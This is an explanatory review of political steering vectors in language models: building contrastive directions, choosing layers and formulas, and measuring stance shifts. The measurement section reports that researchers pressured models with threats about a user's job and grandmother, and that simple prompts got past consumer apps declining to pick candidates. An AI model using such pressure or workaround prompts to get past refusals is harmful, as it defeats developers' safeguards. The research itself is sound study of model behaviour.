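# Steering vectors for political stances in language models, and how to tell stance from reasoning

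## What is a steering vector, and what counts as a political stance?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal calculations while it is writing, to change what it writes. The prompt and the model's trained parameters stay the same. Since 2023, researchers have built steering vectors for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and many other properties, including political stance. If a model gives a mixed answer about the minimum wage, adding a political stance vector may make it argue for raising the wage, and subtracting the vector may make it argue against. The vector can also change things other than the model's stance, and seeing which ones requires a rough understanding of how the model works.

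### Inside the model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) traces the word "cat" through this process. The word becomes an ID number, say 1777, and a lookup table turns that number into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it based on the surrounding text. After the final layer, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

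A token's activation at a given layer is the list of numbers the model computes for that token there. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and an activation of 4,096 numbers at each. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as computing something from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adding the result back to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, small units that bring in information from other tokens, so the activation at "wage" can reflect that "minimum" came just before.

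Researchers use linear probes to find out what an activation contains. They collect activations from labelled texts (true or false, Republican or Democrat) and train a linear model to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. Many of the probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3 per cent accuracy. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes to predict political party from the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using tweets by members of the US Congress. These probes did poorly in the first few layers and were close to their highest accuracy by layer 14. A probe has one weight for each number in the activation, so its weights form a direction in the same space, which researchers can use for steering.

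### The steering equation

The researcher picks a layer, takes the activation h that the model has just computed there, and replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is an ordinary number. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, with h = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and α = 2. Then h′ = (0.2, 0.2, 2.1). Since v has length 1, multiplying h and v entry by entry and summing gives the distance that h reaches along v: −0.2 before the addition, 1.8 after it. The component along v has risen by exactly α, and whatever lies at right angles to v has not moved. A negative α pushes the other way.

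The layers above receive h′ in place of h and produce somewhat different probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token and appends it, and the code usually makes the same addition for each later token until the answer ends. The addition therefore affects the answer both directly at every token and indirectly through the words already written. For example, once a sentence about the minimum wage has begun with "would cost the average family", those words limit how it can continue.

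An experiment needs a baseline. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the model always picks its most probable token, so its outputs don't vary by chance, and the baseline run, with α = 0, uses the same software as the steered runs. Any difference between the outputs therefore comes from α.

### Where the method came from

*Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), which presents a toolkit for building steering vectors, traces the idea to 2020, when Dathathri and colleagues used attribute classifiers to adjust a model's activations during generation. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find a vector that would make a model produce a chosen sentence. Both methods needed an optimisation run, and a simpler method followed in 2023.

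Li and colleagues shifted the output of a few selected attention heads along directions associated with true answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent, though stronger shifts made the model less helpful. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only two prompts. It runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracts one activation from the other, and adds the difference early in a new text. A vector made this way from the word "weddings" got GPT-2-XL to talk about weddings more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 2 per cent without it. But when the method was used to make continuations of posts from the forum /pol/ less toxic, a standard measure of disfluency rose from 19.3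 to 48.0. The expanded version of the paper states that the work did not examine effects on reasoning.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider programme and divided it into reading (finding where a network represents a concept) and control (changing that representation). Late that year, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds of contrastive pairs, texts meant to differ only in the property to be captured. They added the averaged difference at every token after the user's prompt. Most work on political steering builds on one of these two papers.

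The papers use different scales for α. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the averaged difference by α, Li and colleagues measure α in standard deviations of the activations along the chosen direction, and Tam uses a fraction of the activation's length, from 15 to 30 per cent. An α of 2 in one paper is therefore not necessarily a stronger intervention than an α of 0.2 in another. There does seem to be a general limit to how strong the intervention can usefully be. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the text worse, as judged by both human readers and an automatic grader, so they limited the range.

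Steering vectors require access to a model's activations, which the public interfaces of commercial systems do not normally provide. So nearly all the evidence on political steering comes from small open-weight models, with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, and it may not apply to the largest systems.

### Why steer politics at all

One motive for this work is to reduce bias. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) builds vectors from left-leaning and right-leaning prompts for two models of about 7 billion parameters, aiming to weaken any political lean they have. Another motive is to simulate people. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) tries to reconstruct how groups vote from their sociodemographic profiles. It uses prompts, but cites the existence of political directions inside models as a reason to think the approach can work. A third motive is to audit models.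 *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) places models on the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, and tests how stable the coordinates are when the wording or the assigned persona changes. A questionnaire records only a model's answers, whereas *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) learns political vectors inside the model, both to detect its opinions and to change them.

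Prompts can serve all three purposes and take less effort. But a vector's strength is a number, so a researcher can increase it by a tenth without rewriting anything. Researchers might also be able to use a direction inside the model to detect a political lean that careful wording hides.

### What "a concept is a direction" does not guarantee

Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false as stated, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a feature that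 fails the test isn't one of those represented as directions. Lee and colleagues propose tying every claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. Claims of this kind have support in politics. The survey cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found a liberal–conservative direction in the middle layers of three 7-billion-parameter models.

A probe shows that an activation contains information, but Lee and colleagues stress that this does not mean the model uses that information to produce its output. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, such as steering.

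The label on the direction may also be wrong. The survey describes a small network trained on the board game Othello. Probes for black and white stones reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 per cent, because the network represented that distinction linearly. A researcher who looks for left and right may likewise be picking up part of some other distinction, such as government against opposition, or activist prose against official prose.

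Steering with a stance vector v can also change other features, such as formality, if their directions overlap with v. Let u be a direction of length 1 for formality. Steering changes the component of the activation along u by α(v · u), where v · u is the cosine of the angle between the two directions if v also has length 1. At right angles the cosine is zero and formality doesn't change. With a cosine of 0.3 and α = 10, the formality component changes by 3, which is an unintended effect. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that some overlap is unavoidable because a space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model has to represent more concepts than that. The argument is sound, but the overlap could be slight, since even random directions are almost at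 right angles in a space of thousands of dimensions, as Lee and colleagues note. Researchers therefore have to measure the interference for each stance vector, both at the layer of the intervention and in later layers, which are non-linear and can mix features that were separate before.

A direction that works on average may still fail in a particular case. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how early optimism about steering faded as researchers found that its effect varies with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction is often too simple to represent what the model has learned about a behaviour.

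### Six things in one answer

Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour and attaches a summary of one study. At least six things in the answer can change, each in principle independently of the others.

| | In the original answer | After a change in this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The legal wage floor | The answer drifts to immigration |
| Expressed stance | Raise it | Do not raise it |
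| Register | Two plain sentences | The same view as a policy memo, or as an angry post |
| Agreement with the user | The same recommendation whoever asks | A recommendation that follows the user's declared opinion |
| Factual claims | "The study found no job losses" | "The study found heavy job losses" |
| Inference | The study found no losses, so it gives no reason to expect them | The study found no losses, so a raise will destroy jobs |

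Agreement is the easiest of these to mistake for stance. If a user says that a $15 minimum wage would be a disaster and the steered model agrees, steering may have moved the model to the right or made it more agreeable. The only way to tell is to test the model with a second user who holds the opposite opinion. The training data for the two can also overlap. Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, partly from questions about political typology.

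From here on, a vector is specific to stance if it changes the position and leaves the other five as they were.

This standard is strict, but people can meet it, because they can disagree about a policy while agreeing about the facts. Someone who changes sides on the minimum wage usually starts citing different studies, but two economists may both accept that a raise would lift the pay of many workers and put some others out of work, and still differ over which matters more. A test can copy that situation by giving the model both findings and asking for a recommendation. If the steered model accepts both findings but weighs them differently, its stance has changed without affecting its grasp of the evidence. If it has to deny the job losses to reach its new conclusion, the vector has changed more than its stance. Such a vector could still work well for producing sample editorials, but it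 would be a poor way to show that a model's politics can shift while its judgement stays intact.

Tam's experiment shows that steering can fail to isolate stance. When asked to complete "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would", the model steered leftward described long-term benefits for workers and cited an Economic Policy Institute study as showing gains for about 41 million people. Steered rightward, it wrote that the raise would cost the average family about $1,200 a year and cited the libertarian Cato Institute. The topic stayed the same and the stance reversed, but the factual claims changed too. Because each conclusion relies on a different study, we can't tell whether the model would draw the same inference from the same evidence. On repealing Obamacare, steering changed the voice and the authorities cited but not the position. Both directions produced opposition to repeal, one through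 a quotation attributed to a Democratic politician and the other through a list of medical associations.

### Playing a view and holding one

Telling a model to answer as a conservative generally produces a conservative answer, and it also changes the model's internal representations. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) prompts models to adopt liberal and conservative viewpoints and compares how they then represent the 10,000 most common English words. Representations consistent with the persona formed after the halfway point of the network. A political direction in the activations may therefore represent a role the model is playing, and a steering vector built from partisan text may simply induce that role, even though it acts on the activations directly.

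A model's outputs alone do not show whether it holds a political view. *Navigating the digital spectrum* audited models and found that those told to play a centrist gave much the same answers as those given no instruction, so the answers did not distinguish the role from the default. Evidence that a model holds a view should at least show that the view persists without the role instruction, when the question is reworded, and in tasks that don't ask for an opinion, such as marking which of two policy drafts is stronger. Few steering experiments test for this. They measure expressed stance, which is the position a text takes, whatever the model may represent internally.

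## How do contrastive prompts become a steering direction?

To build a steering vector, a researcher collects two sets of texts that differ in the property of interest, runs them through the model and records the activation at one layer for a chosen token of each text. A formula turns the two sets of activations into a single direction, which the researcher adds to the model's activations at a chosen strength. Every step involves a choice, and different choices can give quite different vectors for the same model and political question.

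### Choosing the contrast

Political contrasts come from at least five kinds of material. The table gives an example of each, using the minimum wage, and lists other differences likely to accompany the stance.

| Source of the contrast | Left side / right side | What else tends to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed statements | "A $15 wage lifts families out of poverty" / "A $15 wage destroys entry-level jobs" | Factual claims, vocabulary, moral tone |
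| Agree/disagree answers | "Congress should raise the minimum wage." Agree / Disagree | Agreement itself, the answer word |
| Instructions to adopt a view | "Answer as a progressive" / "Answer as a conservative" | Role-play, stereotyped speech |
| Politicians' names | "Write as Elizabeth Warren" / "Write as Ted Cruz" | Personal voice, fame, home state |
| Real partisan text | Tweets by Democrats / tweets by Republicans | Topics, slogans, events, which party governs |

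To get opposed statements, *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* took 970 headlines from the news site AllSides and had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each. Using the same headline for both statements keeps the topic roughly constant. But the statements reflect how GPT-4o portrays the left and the right, so any habit it has when writing for one side can end up in the vector.

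*Steering Towards Fairness* started from the 62 statements of the Political Compass. The researchers rewrote each one as an opposed pair or attached an agreement template. To get a clear ideological contrast, they kept only pairs whose sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a text's meaning) had a cosine similarity below 0.15. But "raise the minimum wage" and "do not raise the minimum wage" would probably score far above 0.15, so the filter favours pairs that also differ in subject and wording. *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (2026) took the opposite approach to build a partisan axis for classifying social media posts, not for steering a model. The researchers matched left-leaning clusters of posts with the most similar right-leaning clusters, reasoning that similar clusters differ mainly in partisanship. The same reasoning applies to steering, so I think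 matching similar texts is the better rule.

The most closely matched contrastive prompts differ in only one word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) builds an emotion vector from pairs like "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Political positions rarely fit into one word, but an agree/disagree answer comes close. Braun appends one of two answer tokens to the same question, so the two inputs differ only in their last token.

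If every statement in the set leans right, the texts on the "agree" side express both right-wing views and agreement, and the vector will capture both. The researcher can fix this by including equally many left-leaning statements and putting the texts that disagree with them on the right-wing side. Answer letters also need balancing, which the researcher can do by swapping A and B in half the items. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the effect of unbalanced labels in a task where a model labels one sentence as following from another or contradicting it. The model's failures fell mostly under one label, so a vector meant to separate success from failure mostly captured a preference for the other label. Changing the extraction formula didn't help.

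Instructions to adopt a view are easy to produce in bulk. The toolkit by Siddique and colleagues puts "Act as if you are extremely" in front of two opposite phrases and combines each with several hundred sentence openings. An advantage is that everything except the phrase matches word for word. Subtracting one role from the other removes whatever they share, such as being extreme, but not a caricature specific to one side. The instruction can also affect much more than policy answers, since the personas in *Persona Perspectives* changed how models represented ordinary words.

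Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models to write as named US legislators and trained probes to predict each legislator's position on a standard scale computed from roll-call votes. This gives graded labels instead of two categories, but a name also brings in everything else the model associates with the person. Real partisan text, such as Tam's congressional tweets, doesn't rely on a model's impression of either party. But the tweets aren't matched pairs, so if one party tweets more about health care and the other more about the border, the vector will partly capture topic.

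### A confound in two coordinates

Suppose an activation had only two coordinates, position (negative for left, positive for right) and formality. The left texts are mostly social media posts, and average (−1, 0). The right texts are mostly policy memos, and average (1, 1). Subtracting the averages gives

(1, 1) − (−1, 0) = (2, 1)

Adding this vector moves the model 2 units to the right and also makes it 1 unit more formal. The arithmetic does not separate the intended change from the unintended one. To remove the shift in formality, the researcher doubles each set of texts, adding formal left texts at (−1, 1) and informal right texts at (1, 0). The averages become (−1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), and the difference is (2, 0).

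The same thing happens in real models. In image generation, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction built from prompts that paired young women with old men. Moving along it changed people's gender as well as their age, so the researchers balanced the pairs. Formality features can also bring in political content. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) took its formality features from news articles and government proceedings and applied them to LLaDA, a language model that generates text by diffusion. Instead of writing formal film reviews, the model repeated "president of the Senate" over and over. The researchers then switched to formality features taken from film reviews.

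Balancing only works for differences that someone has thought of. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates a formality contrast with a professional email about quarterly performance and a text to a friend about how the quarter went. These also differ in medium and audience, and probably in how much the reader cares about the numbers. Balancing can also introduce errors. If the formal left-wing texts are more moderate than the informal ones, adding them changes the position coordinate too. Another option is to remove the unwanted component afterwards, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does for incidental topic and style.

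### How much the contrast matters

In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) argue that building the contrast is a central problem in steering. Positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format and task framing, and the resulting vector may encode any of these differences instead of the concept.

Their alternative uses prompts in which the model guesses a word from a list of clues. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", one prompt lists money, finance, teller and account, and the other lists money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues keep the subject fixed, while the others point to either "bank" or "treasury". GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and filters cut them to about 130. The filters remove lists that give the answer away, pairs whose lengths differ by more than two tokens, and near-duplicates. They also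 remove contrasts that a linear probe can't separate well in the activations of the model being steered, since a vector built from those is unlikely to encode the concept.

Wang and colleagues extended the method from words to behaviour. On Llama 3.1 8B, their clue-list vectors steered more strongly than vectors made from the multiple-choice items of Panickssery and colleagues, with roughly half the off-target effect. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 2. On 120 prompts containing leading claims by a user, the multiple-choice vector raised honest correction from 0.39 to 1.24, and the clue-list vector raised it to 1.54. On 100 harmless prompts, where agreeing or complying was right, the multiple-choice vector raised unwanted disagreement from 0.12 to 0.62, and the clue-list vector raised it to 0.30. The results for refusal followed the same pattern.

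That doesn't prove artefacts caused the difference, because the clue-list vector was also an average of three vectors, and averaging alone may have helped. Wang and colleagues call their behavioural results preliminary, and none of their targets was political.

They also built several vectors towards the same word from different starting words, such as one to "bank" from "treasury" and one to "bank" from "lender". For the three target words they examined, the cosine similarity between vectors to the same word was around 0.3 to 0.4, so they pointed in noticeably different directions. A vector from left to right might likewise differ from a vector from centre to right, even if researchers label both "right-wing".

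### Which token to read

The researcher also has to decide whether to record the activation at one token or average over several. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Steering Signals Come From* that averaging activations over texts that express the desired view works badly.

They used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of target: mentioning a particular thing such as coffee, writing in a particular style, refusing, and talking nonsense. For an emoji-heavy style, the source text could be an instruction to use emojis followed by a question, the same text with an emoji-filled answer attached, or the answer alone. The formulas for extracting a direction and the method of adding it stayed the same. An output counted as a success if another model judged that it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. The average success rates were:

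| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source for a steering vector contains no example of the behaviour. Ye and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a model's state just before it produces something from its state afterwards. At the end of an instruction to use emojis, the model is about to use them, so the activation there works well for making it do so again. After the answer, the activation mostly reflects what the text already contains.

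They tested this explanation on 16 tasks, such as giving antonyms, where the model's work is done once it has produced the answer. When the model was given "big", vectors from its state just before "small" steered far better than vectors from text that already included "small". They also removed the component along a direction extracted from states before the answer from the vectors built from instruction, question and answer together. Success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 on Gemma 2 9B, and by 8 and 19 percentage points on the other two models. Vectors from answers with a sustained style seem to work partly because the model is still preparing to continue that style at many points in the answer.

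An activation just before an answer also reflects things unrelated to the target, such as the chat format and the question. So Ye and colleagues ran each prompt again without the target instruction or examples, keeping only the last question and the beginning of the answer, and subtracted that activation. With averaged vectors on Gemma, success was 0.288 using positive examples alone, 0.601 after subtracting ordinary negative examples, and 0.863 with the new subtraction. The corresponding figures for Llama were 0.168, 0.348 and 0.546. The political equivalent would be to take the activation from a right-wing prompt about the minimum wage and subtract the activation from a neutral prompt on the same topic, instead of a left-wing one.

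It isn't clear how far these results apply to political stance. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* reads the last token of a finished statement, which resembles one of the weaker conditions in the table. But a position, like a style, persists from sentence to sentence in an argument, so political text may be a better source than antonyms. The success score also doesn't penalize most side effects. An instruction to argue like a conservative might give a strong vector because it changes the model's role, tone and sources along with its position. The absolute scores are probably inflated, since Ye and colleagues report the best score over all the layers and strengths they tried.

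### Which layer to read

In *Fine-Grained Interpretation*, activations for left and right statements on economics overlapped almost completely in the early layers of Llama 3 8B and separated clearly after the middle. To see where steering worked, the researchers added a left-leaning vector at layer 3, 10 or 25 and examined the activations at layer 26. Adding the vector very early or very late either distorted the activations or hardly changed them, while adding it in between moved them towards those for left-leaning statements. For full answers, the researchers steered at layers 15 to 25.

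Wang and colleagues instead searched every layer and kept the one that worked best on a held-out 10 per cent of their test prompts. For words, the best layer was 11 of 32 in Llama and 8 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For behaviours in Llama, it was 13 or 14. The middle of the network is a reasonable place to start, but the best layer depends on the model and the target.

### Three formulas for the direction

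Given n pairs of texts, let h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ be the model's activations on the right and left texts in pair i, and let dᵢ = h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ be their difference.

The difference in means is the average of these:

v = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that anything the two texts in a pair share, such as the topic of the minimum wage, cancels out. The average difference is the same however the texts are paired, so the two sides need only cover the same topics in the same proportions overall.

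The first principal component is the direction along which the differences are largest overall:

v = the vector w of length 1 that maximises Σ (dᵢ · w)²

The first principal component of the differences usually resembles the difference in means when the pairs all differ in the same way. But centring the differences first, by subtracting their average from each, removes the shift they share. For example, two pairs might have differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) in position and formality. Without centring, the first component is (1, 0), which is position. Centring leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component becomes formality. One way to avoid this is to include the negative of every difference, as *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) does, so that the average is already zero. Centring can still work.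 Ye and colleagues describe using centred differences and found that version their strongest. This could happen if some pairs express the target much more strongly than others, because the differences then vary mainly along the target. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the researcher also has to check which end is politically left.

A linear probe learns from the labels. Logistic regression models the probability that a text is right-wing as

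P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and chooses the weights w and the constant b to make the labels of the training texts as probable as possible. Ridge regression suits numerical labels such as a legislator's voting score yᵢ, and minimises

Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The last term keeps the weights small. Logistic probes generally use a similar penalty, because with thousands of coordinates and fewer texts, many sets of weights can fit the training data perfectly. Either way, the steering vector is w divided by its length.

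*Fine-Grained Interpretation* compared how accurately all three kinds of vector classified new statements as left or right on eight open models. Probes averaged between 92 and 96 per cent, depending on the model. The difference in means ranged from 64 to 92 per cent, and the principal component from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 84. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because a probe learns the cut-off between left and right, while the other two methods used zero. On Mistral 7B, the principal component was only 54 per cent accurate, yet the researchers used a vector of that type to steer the same model's answer about inherited wealth in both directions. This is only one example, but it suggests that classification accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a vector steers.

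### Why the best probe may not be the best vector to add

A probe can improve its predictions by using information that isn't part of the concept. In the balanced example, left and right texts differ by (2, 0) on average, so their average formality is the same. If both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each side, more formal texts also tend to score further right. A very formal left-wing memo may get about the same position score as a casual right-wing post. The best linear classifier corrects for this by subtracting 0.8 times the formality score from the position score, so its weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). This separates the two sides by 3.3 standard deviations, compared with 2 using position alone.

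The probe is a clear improvement as a classifier, but steering with it makes right-wing text less formal, even though the two sides didn't differ in formality. Balancing the data fixed this for the difference in means but not for the probe.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined this with a family of directions that runs from one method to the other:

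v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the difference in means, I is the identity matrix and Σ describes how activations vary and correlate within each side. When λ is small, the formula corrects heavily for those correlations, as a good probe does, and the correction fades as λ grows until only Δ is left. In the example, λ = 0 gives (1, −0.8), λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4) and λ = 9 gives (1, −0.08).

They tested the family on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The best probes scored a random positive text higher than a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference in means. In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model towards true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference in means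 did when both had the same effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them beat the difference in means by 27 to 56 per cent. But when the researchers matched the texts used for probing and steering, that gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

The choice of method sometimes makes little difference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference in means and found average cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion in its two models. For honesty, the similarities were 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases because it separates the examples better. But in Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness results,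 the method that separated the examples better produced the weaker steering vector. Political text is probably one of the harder cases, and the two methods differed widely at detecting party in Tam's tweets.

*Steering Towards Fairness* may have this problem. Its method section uses logistic regression weights, although the caption of its pipeline diagram describes a difference in means. The method then combines vectors from five layers, giving more weight to layers that classify the prompts better, and adds the combined vector at all five. If the best direction for classification differs from the best direction for steering, this may give the most weight to the wrong layers. The method also trains the classifier on activations rescaled so that every coordinate has the same spread, but adds the classifier's weights to activations on their original scale, where the weights no longer point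 in quite the same direction.

### Setting the strength

Most researchers try several values of α and look for one that changes the answers without ruining them. When *Fine-Grained Interpretation* steered Mistral 7B rightward on inheritance, a strength of 1.5 produced an answer that supported inheritance but still mentioned concerns. At 2.5, the answer was still supportive but less coherent. *Steering Towards Fairness* settled on 1.0 and found that its measure of bias reduction got worse at higher values.

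A value that suits one model may be far too strong for another. Sadeghi and Becker multiply α by the length of the activation, but even so they used strengths ten times smaller for Gemma, whose activations are much longer than those of the other two models. To compare vectors fairly, they measured how much each one disturbed the model on neutral sentences:

K = average over neutral sentences of KL(p₀ ‖ p)

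where p₀ and p are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with steering, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. K is zero if steering changes nothing. They compared every direction at the same K, so that no vector could come out ahead just by pushing harder. For a political vector, a researcher could use sentences about cooking or geography, find the strength at which each candidate vector reaches the chosen K, and then compare how far each one moves the answers on the minimum wage. However, two vectors that disturb a sentence about cooking equally may still do different amounts of damage to an argument about wages.

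## How is a change of stance measured and checked?

A researcher tests a stance vector by putting the same questions to the model with and without steering and comparing the answers. There are four common ways to turn the answers into numbers. The researcher can record which of a few fixed answers the model picks, compare the probabilities of two answers, have people or another model rate free text, or count refusals and other unusable answers. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same vector.

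### Picking from a list

On a forced-choice test, the model must pick one of a few fixed answers. The Political Compass offers four, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and computes its two coordinates from a weighted sum of the answers. Such tests take little computing and are easy to score. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) used the Compass because the experiment involved millions of responses, and generating longer ones would have taken too much computing.

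Researchers have known about the weaknesses of the Political Compass Test since early 2024, when *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reported results from ten models. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave the test to language models had used prompts designed to make the model pick an option. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models never gave a usable answer, and even the model that answered most often failed to give one for about a quarter of the propositions. The researchers then tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 hardly ever complied, Llama 2 stopped complying once the prompt mentioned bad consequences, and one version of Mistral 7B complied every time.

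Small changes of wording mattered too. Changing the prompt from asking how GPT-3.5 "perceives" each proposition to asking it to "state" its opinion moved its coordinates from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That shift of about 3 points is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020. A steering experiment keeps the wording fixed, so rewording can't explain a shift between the steered and unsteered runs. But a vector that moves the model 2 points under one wording might not move it at all under another, so the experiment needs to test several wordings.

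### Comparing the probabilities of two answers

A model that still picks the left-wing answer after steering may have come closer to picking the right-wing one. To detect this, researchers compare the two answers' probabilities:

m = log P(right-wing answer) − log P(left-wing answer)

The effect of steering, Δm, is the value of m with steering minus its value without. Suppose the model gives the left-wing answer a probability of 0.6 and the right-wing answer 0.3, so that m = log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69. If steering changes these to 0.5 and 0.4, m rises to log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 and Δm is 0.47, although the left-wing answer is still the most likely. Many papers use logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Log-probabilities are the logits minus a constant that is the same for every answer, so m is the same either way.

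This measure is sensitive, but it uses only the probabilities of the two answers. If the model nearly always begins with "As an AI", those probabilities might be 0.0006 and 0.0003, which also gives an m of −0.69. Steering could then produce a Δm of 0.47 without changing anything a user would see. The measure also usually covers only the first token of an answer, so it doesn't show what the model would argue in an essay.

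### How forcing a choice can produce a lean

A model might discuss both sides of the minimum wage 98 per cent of the time, support a raise 1.1 per cent of the time and oppose one 0.9 per cent of the time. Its open answers would look balanced. But if a researcher rules out balanced answers and takes the more probable of the other two, the model supports the raise every time. If it had a similarly slight left lean on every issue, this method would make it look uniformly left-wing.

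IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports an example from October 2026. Convovo, a research and design studio, used developer interfaces to ask two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 US congressional and gubernatorial races. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 per cent. The consumer apps declined to answer the same question, although Tapan Parikh, who led the study, said simple prompts got round this and mostly produced the same picks. The 97 per cent doesn't show how strong the preference is, because a slight but consistent preference would give the same score. The models also searched the web and cited different sources, which may account for part of the split.

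A fixed list of answers can also change how readily a model agrees. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write blog posts and opinion pieces about the Compass propositions, still telling them to take a clear side. On 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Neither model switched in the opposite direction on any proposition. On the test's scales, most of these changes were to the right and towards libertarianism, but the one-way pattern suggests that the format affected the models' tendency to agree. Researchers can check this by reversing the propositions.

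Forced-choice questions are therefore suitable for detecting a small lean, but researchers need open-ended answers to support claims about what users will read.

### The developers' tests

The models in the 2024 critique are now several generations old, but the Political Compass remains in use. Lott's website Tracking AI gives it to current chatbots every day. *Political Ideology Shifts* defends the test by citing a finding that models lean the same way on various psychometric tests. But if those tests also use fixed answers, their agreement is weak evidence of how models lean in open text. Large developers have built evaluations around the kinds of requests users make.

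OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Neutral questions produced little bias, while charged ones produced more, especially the liberal ones. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that what the paper reveals doesn't match OpenAI's talk of objectivity. Several of the five measures concern how the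 model treats the user, and a model could do well on them while making one-sided factual errors.

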